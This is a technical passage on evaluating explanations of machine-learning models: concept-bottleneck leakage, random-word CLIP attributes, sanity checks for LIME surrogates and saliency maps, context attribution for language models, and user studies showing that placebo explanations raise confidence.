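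Incomplete concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow 75% accuracy, since they determine the label when they agree and leave a 50% chance of guessing it when they don't. A bottleneck model trained on concepts and labels together exceeded 90%. It had encoded information about the third quantity in the scores for the other two, and the final model overstated the importance of one of them. This distortion resembles the omitted-variable bias of a linear surrogate. Adding a spare, unnamed concept didn't reliably solve the problem, because information about the missing quantity often ended up elsewhere.

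### Random words that classify birds

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so newer systems get concepts from language models. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for visual attributes that distinguish 200 bird species. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, to score how well each attribute matched each photograph, then fitted a linear classifier to the scores. For comparison, they replaced each attribute with one to five random English words.

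With 512 attributes, the random words did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

Linear algebra explains this. Let v be the image's list of numbers and tᵢ the list for text i, both scaled to length one. Each score is the product tᵢ·v, so a linear classifier on K scores computes

u₁(t₁·v) + … + u_K(t_K·v) = (u₁t₁ + … + u_Kt_K)·v

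The version of CLIP in this test describes each image with 512 numbers. If 512 texts point in independent directions, the sum in brackets can be any list of 512 numbers, so the classifier can do anything a linear classifier on the original image features can, whatever the texts say. Yan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that random texts in CLIP are nearly at right angles to one another. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random words when many were used, because their directions are too alike, but better when few were used, because being about birds then helps.

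So we can learn little about the attributes from high accuracy when there are as many of them as image features, just as we can learn little from a close fit when a surrogate has as many weights as neighbours. With fewer attributes, accuracy starts to depend on their content. Yan and colleagues searched for small sets that work well and reached 60.3% accuracy with 32 attributes, about the same as the 60.9% that an earlier method reached with 200. *VLG-CBM* (2024) finds in a theoretical analysis that leakage can occur even in an untrained concept layer. It proposes comparing models by their accuracy under a limit on the number of concepts the final layer effectively uses.

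### Attempts to stop the leakage

Hard scores don't fully solve the problem, since a hundred random hard concepts still gave 78%. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising the information that concept scores share with one another, and getting experts to help define the concepts. They also suggest using leakage as a diagnostic, because if soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. The title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows that not all researchers consider leakage a defect.

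*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that penalises class information in the concept scores. It also replaces the usual final layer with a more flexible one, because a final layer that is too simple encourages the network to encode extra information in the scores. Early in training, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed clearly between the predicted classes. Later, the distributions for three of the classes had nearly merged, while the concept predictions had become more accurate. The paper also tests for leakage by replacing predicted concept scores with the true ones. If this makes a model less accurate, the model was relying on information that the correction removed.

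Measures of leakage can also mislead, because a model can score well by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of bottleneck model by how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the worst of the four 0.108, in a single training run each. The best, called ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

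## Checks to make before trusting a surrogate explanation

As recently as 2026, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* took a high R² as a sign that LIME's weights represent the model well, as did Bouyahia and Kalogeratos. Both papers compute R² on perturbed copies of the instance, but neither definition requires copies that LIME didn't use to fit the surrogate. Even on new copies, R² measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, which doesn't establish that its weights represent the model well.

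The second paper's own example shows why this matters. It explains a network that detects faults in a power line from six readings, three currents and three voltages. Overfitting is no concern here, since six noise features and 5,000 copies would give an R² of only about 0.001. But in a healthy three-phase line the three currents add up to almost zero at every moment. The surrogates 0.3·I_a and −0.3·I_b − 0.3·I_c therefore return nearly the same value for every reading from such a line, although one puts all its weight on phase A and the other puts none there. LIME can choose between them only by changing each current independently, which produces readings that a healthy line never gives. (The fidelity of 1.00 that the paper reports for this detector is SHAP's. SHAP's scores are designed to add up to the prediction, so a value near 1 is no surprise.)

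Anyone who can query the model can do better than this with a few cheap checks.

### A letter to the gas company

In an invented example, a gas company uses a network to sort customer letters. One letter has 150 different words, and the network gives it a 0.90 probability of being urgent. The company doesn't know that the network gives 0.90 to any version of this letter that contains both "gas" and "smell", and 0.05 to every other version.

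The company runs LIME with 200 altered copies. Each copy keeps about half the words, all copies count equally, and the fit is plain least squares. R² comes out at 0.92, which many people would accept. The table compares this run with one that uses 5,000 copies. The values are approximate averages over many runs, from standard regression theory:

| | 200 copies | 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the copies used for the fit | 0.92 | 0.68 |
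| R² on new copies | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| R² after shuffling the features and refitting | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Weights of "gas" and "smell" | 0.43 each | 0.43 each |
| Typical size of an ignored word's weight | 0.06 | 0.006 |

### Fit a constant

One check is to fit a second surrogate that has only an intercept and compare its errors with those of the full surrogate. For the letter, the intercept is the network's average output over the copies, about 0.26. That puts the letter in the wrong class, so a surrogate that gets the class right must do so through its weights. The check doesn't show whether those weights are sound or fitted to chance patterns.

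If the constant had also matched the prediction, the full surrogate's match would not have been evidence about any word. The words might still matter in combinations that LIME rarely deletes.

Comparing the surrogate with a constant baseline is most important when fidelity is measured as agreement on the predicted class. The network classifies only a quarter of the copies as urgent, so a surrogate that always predicts "not urgent" agrees with it 75% of the time. R² already includes this comparison, because always predicting the mean scores zero. *LEAFAGE* (2018), which introduces another method based on local linear models, included a baseline that always predicts the majority class. LIME beat that baseline in every setting, with six kinds of classifier.

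### Score the surrogate on new copies

One check is to draw new copies in the same way, query the network on them, and compute R² without refitting the surrogate. For the surrogate fitted to 200 copies, R² falls from 0.92 to −0.38, which means a constant prediction would match the network better than the surrogate does. LIME fitted 150 weights to only 200 outputs, so much of the apparent fit was chance.

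With 5,000 copies, R² is 0.68 on the copies used for the fit and 0.66 on new ones. This surrogate is much better, but the company would report a lower R² for it. Adding more copies won't explain the remaining third of the variation, because a linear surrogate can't represent an effect that two words have only when they appear together.

A surrogate that fails this check can still have some weights right. Even with 200 copies, "gas" and "smell" get about 0.43 each, while the largest weight among the 148 words the model ignores is usually about 0.18. Passing the check doesn't guarantee correct weights either, because a feature that is only correlated with the real cause also predicts well on new points from the same source.

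Two details are easy to get wrong. If someone has added noise to the features, the altered copies of the case need fresh noise. If the neighbours are recorded cases instead of altered copies, the case being explained must be left out of the fit, or the surrogate may return the output it was given for that case.

### Refit on shuffled features or noise

One check is to shuffle the lists of words among the copies, leave the network's outputs in place, and fit the surrogate again. This breaks every link between words and outputs but keeps the relationships among the words. Replacing the features with independent random numbers breaks those relationships too, and mainly shows how well a surrogate can fit with that many features of any kind.

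With 200 copies, a surrogate fitted to shuffled lists reaches an R² of 0.75, so much of the original 0.92 could be due to the number of features. With 5,000 copies, the shuffled R² is 0.03, so hardly any of the original 0.68 is due to the number of features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning such comparisons into a significance test. If the original fit beats all of B shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is just below 0.05 for B = 20. The test takes little compute because refitting needs no new queries to the network. The surrogate with 200 copies would pass easily, since shuffled fits rarely get above 0.85, yet it predicts new copies worse than a constant would. Passing shows that the features carry some information about the outputs, but not that the surrogate is good.

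The comparison should use R² or a similar measure over the whole neighbourhood. The predicted class at the instance can stay the same after any amount of shuffling because the intercept alone may preserve it, as it probably did when LIME matched the networks' predictions using noisy pixels.

### Drop random features

One check is to refit the surrogate many times, each time on a random half of the words, and record the weights as well as R². With plenty of copies, R² is about 0.67 in the roughly one quarter of refits that include both "gas" and "smell", about 0.33 in the half that include only one of them, and about 0 in the quarter that include neither. Each word's weight is 0.43 in every refit that includes it.

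When LIME deletes words independently, the fit should fall while the weights stay steady. If the fit to the prediction had stayed perfect with almost no words left, the intercept would be the likely cause.

Suppose a regulator can't query the network and has only 5,000 old letters with their scores. "Gas" occurs in half of them, "smell" in half, and both together in 45%. A surrogate fitted to these letters has an R² of 0.91 with both words and 0.82 without "gas", but dropping "gas" raises the weight of "smell" from 0.43 to 0.77. When dropping a feature changes the fit little but changes another feature's weight a lot, the two share information, and part of one's weight may belong to the other. The regulator can run this check only on features that someone recorded.

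### Repeat with new seeds

One check is to run LIME again on the same letter with new random copies. The weights vary by about 0.06 from run to run with 200 copies, and by about 0.006 with 5,000. A weight of 0.05 from a 200-copy run could easily change sign in the next run, so the company should ignore it.

A surrogate can have stable weights and still fit the model poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos applied LIME with a linear surrogate to a neural network trained on California house prices. The stability score was 0.999, but R² was only 0.297. They attribute such near-perfect stability largely to the surrogate's inflexibility. This seems right, because fitting a straight line to a curve can give the same line every time, even if it fits poorly.

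### Change a feature and query the model

One check is to delete "smell" from the letter and rerun the network. The output drops from 0.90 to 0.05, which shows that the network uses the word. The drop is about twice LIME's weight of 0.43 for "smell" because LIME averages over copies of the letter with and without "gas", and "smell" makes no difference in the copies without "gas".

Deleting the word that LIME ranks third leaves the output at 0.90. This is evidence against that weight, but it doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the word. In another letter, "leak" and "leaking" might each be enough for the network to classify it as urgent, so deleting either one alone would change nothing. Deleting features in pairs helps detect such cases. Here, four queries (both words, each alone, neither) are enough to determine the network's whole rule, which no linear surrogate can express. LIME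 was still useful for finding the pair, because a letter with 150 words has 11,175 possible pairs.

This last check works only if changing a feature also changes the network's input, so it can't be used for the household survey or the satellite images.

### LEAF

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, turned several checks of this kind into a software framework called LEAF. Apart from the number of features an explanation shows, it computes four scores:

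- local fidelity, the agreement between the surrogate's and the model's classes over a neighbourhood;
- local concordance, which is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| at the instance itself, using only the features that the explanation shows;
- reiteration similarity, the overlap between the sets of features chosen in different runs (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set);
- prescriptivity, which measures whether changing the features as the surrogate suggests would take the model to its decision boundary.

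Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each on a random forest's prediction that a person had a 0.72 probability of being a frequent consumer of caffeine. The forest used ten features, such as personality traits, and the explanations kept the top four. LIME had higher local fidelity (0.762 against SHAP's 0.375), so it did better over the neighbourhood, which is what it is fitted to. SHAP did better at the instance, with an average concordance of 0.949 against LIME's 0.78.

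A surrogate that returned 0.5 for everybody would also get a concordance of 0.78 here (1 − |0.72 − 0.5|). One that matched the prediction through its intercept alone would get a perfect 1. LEAF doesn't compare surrogates with a constant or with refits on noise, so its scores should be reported with both comparisons.

Reiteration similarity also depends on how many features the explanation shows. If the gas company displays two words, it gets "gas" and "smell" every time and a similarity of 1. If it displays four, the other two are words the model ignores, and they change from run to run. Two runs then typically share two of their six distinct words, and the similarity drops to about a third, although LIME has found the right words both times.

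Amparore and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that LIME reached high local fidelity on the caffeine data only for linear models, logistic models and random forests. Its surrogates for a small neural network and a support vector machine were poor. SHAP returned the same explanation every time on this dataset because ten features have only 1,024 subsets, and SHAP can evaluate them all. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample, and its explanations varied too.

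Prescriptivity resembles the last check on the gas company's letter, but it changes several features together. For a fictional patient, changing three features, including systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered a network's estimate of heart risk from 0.81 to 0.49. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it worked well. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) criticises LEAF's theory as mathematically inconsistent, and at least one formula looks wrong. As printed, the formula changes each feature by enough to reach the boundary alone, so changing three at once would overshoot by a wide margin. The example evidently used a different calculation.

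Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a broader set of criteria for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They tested two methods that mark important regions of an image with a heatmap, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers reduced the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy remained stable. They measured plausibility by how much the heatmap overlapped with the lesion's true position. This is useful to a radiologist, but a heatmap can mark the lesion even if the model's prediction depended on other parts of the image.

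### Random networks and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a plausible saliency map can be misleading. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its apparent importance to a network. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

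Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the signs of the scores no longer agreed with the original ones.

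*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. It highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one.

These studies concern saliency maps, so applying the same idea to LIME requires some care. A random network is still a function, perhaps even a smooth one, and LIME may describe it faithfully, so a high R² on a random network is not in itself a failure. LIME would fail if it gave similar weights for a random network and a trained one, because those weights would then reflect the input or the sampling rather than the network.

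*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that "responded" because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper repeats this with BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the network's activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity beat chance.

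A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. A better-than-chance result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with what the same method finds in a random network, as well as with chance. It also distinguishes ordinary estimation error from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Inferring good weights from a high R² is such a mismatch, and adding more copies will not fix it.

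### An ablation score called fidelity

An audit from August 2026 shows that a check can itself mislead. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, predicted levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. They had 253 records and used 208 for training. One of their models, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. They ranked its features with LIME and SHAP, replaced the top k features with their average values, and computed

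F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They call this fidelity, but it is an ablation score. It measures how far the model's output moves when features are removed, and it contains no surrogate outputs at all. A LIME surrogate with an R² of zero could get any value.

The scores at three of their five levels were:

| Model and explainer | 3 features replaced | 10 replaced | 82 replaced |
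|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

By the formula, a score near 1 means that replacing the features barely changed the output. Ralinirina and colleagues sometimes interpret it the opposite way. They take the neural network's score of 0.984 as a sign that LIME's top three features are "genuinely important", but replacing those features changed the output by only 1.6% on average. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

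The error also affects the overall "Trust Score", which averages this score with a measure of robustness. For the neural network, LIME gets 0.81 and SHAP gets 0.73. If a larger change raised an explanation's score instead, SHAP would score higher, at about 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

XGBoost's flat row is harder to interpret. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence, arguing that the output shifts by about the same fraction whichever features they remove. Their numbers also fit a more favorable explanation, that the model uses almost nothing but the top three features, so replacing another 79 has no further effect. The average of 0.62 may also hide a split, with the output falling to zero for 38% of the records and not changing for the rest. The audit lacks a control that replaces three randomly chosen features, which would help to decide. If the output did not change, the top three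 would be special, but if it moved by the same 38%, the ranking would be worthless.

### Sentences in place of words

Linear surrogates are now also used to explain language models, which often answer questions from documents they are given. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find the sentences that led a model to its answer. The method deletes random subsets of sentences and computes the probability p of the original answer after each deletion. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits the surrogate with Lasso, which sets most weights to zero.

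In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' main example, about the weather in Antarctica, the surrogate assigns weights to 98 sentences but is fit on only 32 deletions. Least squares without a penalty could fit any 32 outputs exactly. Lasso can succeed here because the answer depended mainly on two sentences, but its fit on those 32 deletions doesn't by itself show that it did. The researchers therefore measured the surrogates' errors on held-out deletions, and found that Lasso predicted the outputs for these well after being fit on only a few others.

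There are two further ways to score the weights. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when the k sentences with the highest weights are removed. If the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is log 10, or 2.3. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across random deletions of sentences, between the summed weights of the remaining sentences and the answer's actual probability.

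A surrogate can't score well on LDS by using its intercept alone to return the right probability every time. If all the weights are zero, every sum is the same and there is nothing to rank. But LDS ignores size, so sums that rank the deletions correctly get a perfect score even if they are ten times too large. This is a reason to measure the error on held-out deletions too.

A surrogate that is mostly intercept can be the correct result here. If a model learned the answer in training, deleting sentences hardly changes the answer's probability, so all the weights should be near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want this result because it shows the user that the answer didn't come from the documents.

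*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through long conversations, still uses the method, with 64 passes through the model per call, while its attention-based alternatives need one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists the top-k drop and LDS among existing ways to evaluate such methods. Deleting each sentence in turn would directly answer the simplest question, what changes when that sentence is removed, but it takes one pass per sentence. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few passes are enough to approximate all of those deletions at once.

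### Whether people notice

Few people who receive an explanation will run any of these checks, so it matters whether they can recognise a bad explanation by reading it. The law students who judged a bail model trusted it far more when its explanation left out race and gender. Other researchers have tested explanations unrelated to the case being explained.

In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants had to classify the size of a model's error. Everyone saw the features, the SHAP scores and some performance figures. Some also got a written explanation generated by a language model, either for the case in front of them or, as a placebo, for a different case:

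| | Responses | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The real explanations made people more confident (p = 0.002) without a detectable gain in accuracy. The placebos seemed to raise confidence too, though less clearly (p = 0.051), and the difference in confidence between real and placebo explanations could easily be due to chance. With 240 responses in each group, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the real explanations may have improved accuracy a little. There is little evidence in these figures that participants noticed the placebos described another case.

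Better explanations can help people in ways that their questionnaire answers don't show. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved chess puzzles with help from an AI system that gave either useful explanations or placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain nothing a player could use. The two groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much they thought the explanations explained. The group with placebic explanations also did quite well while practising, but scored significantly lower on the puzzles than the group with useful ones.
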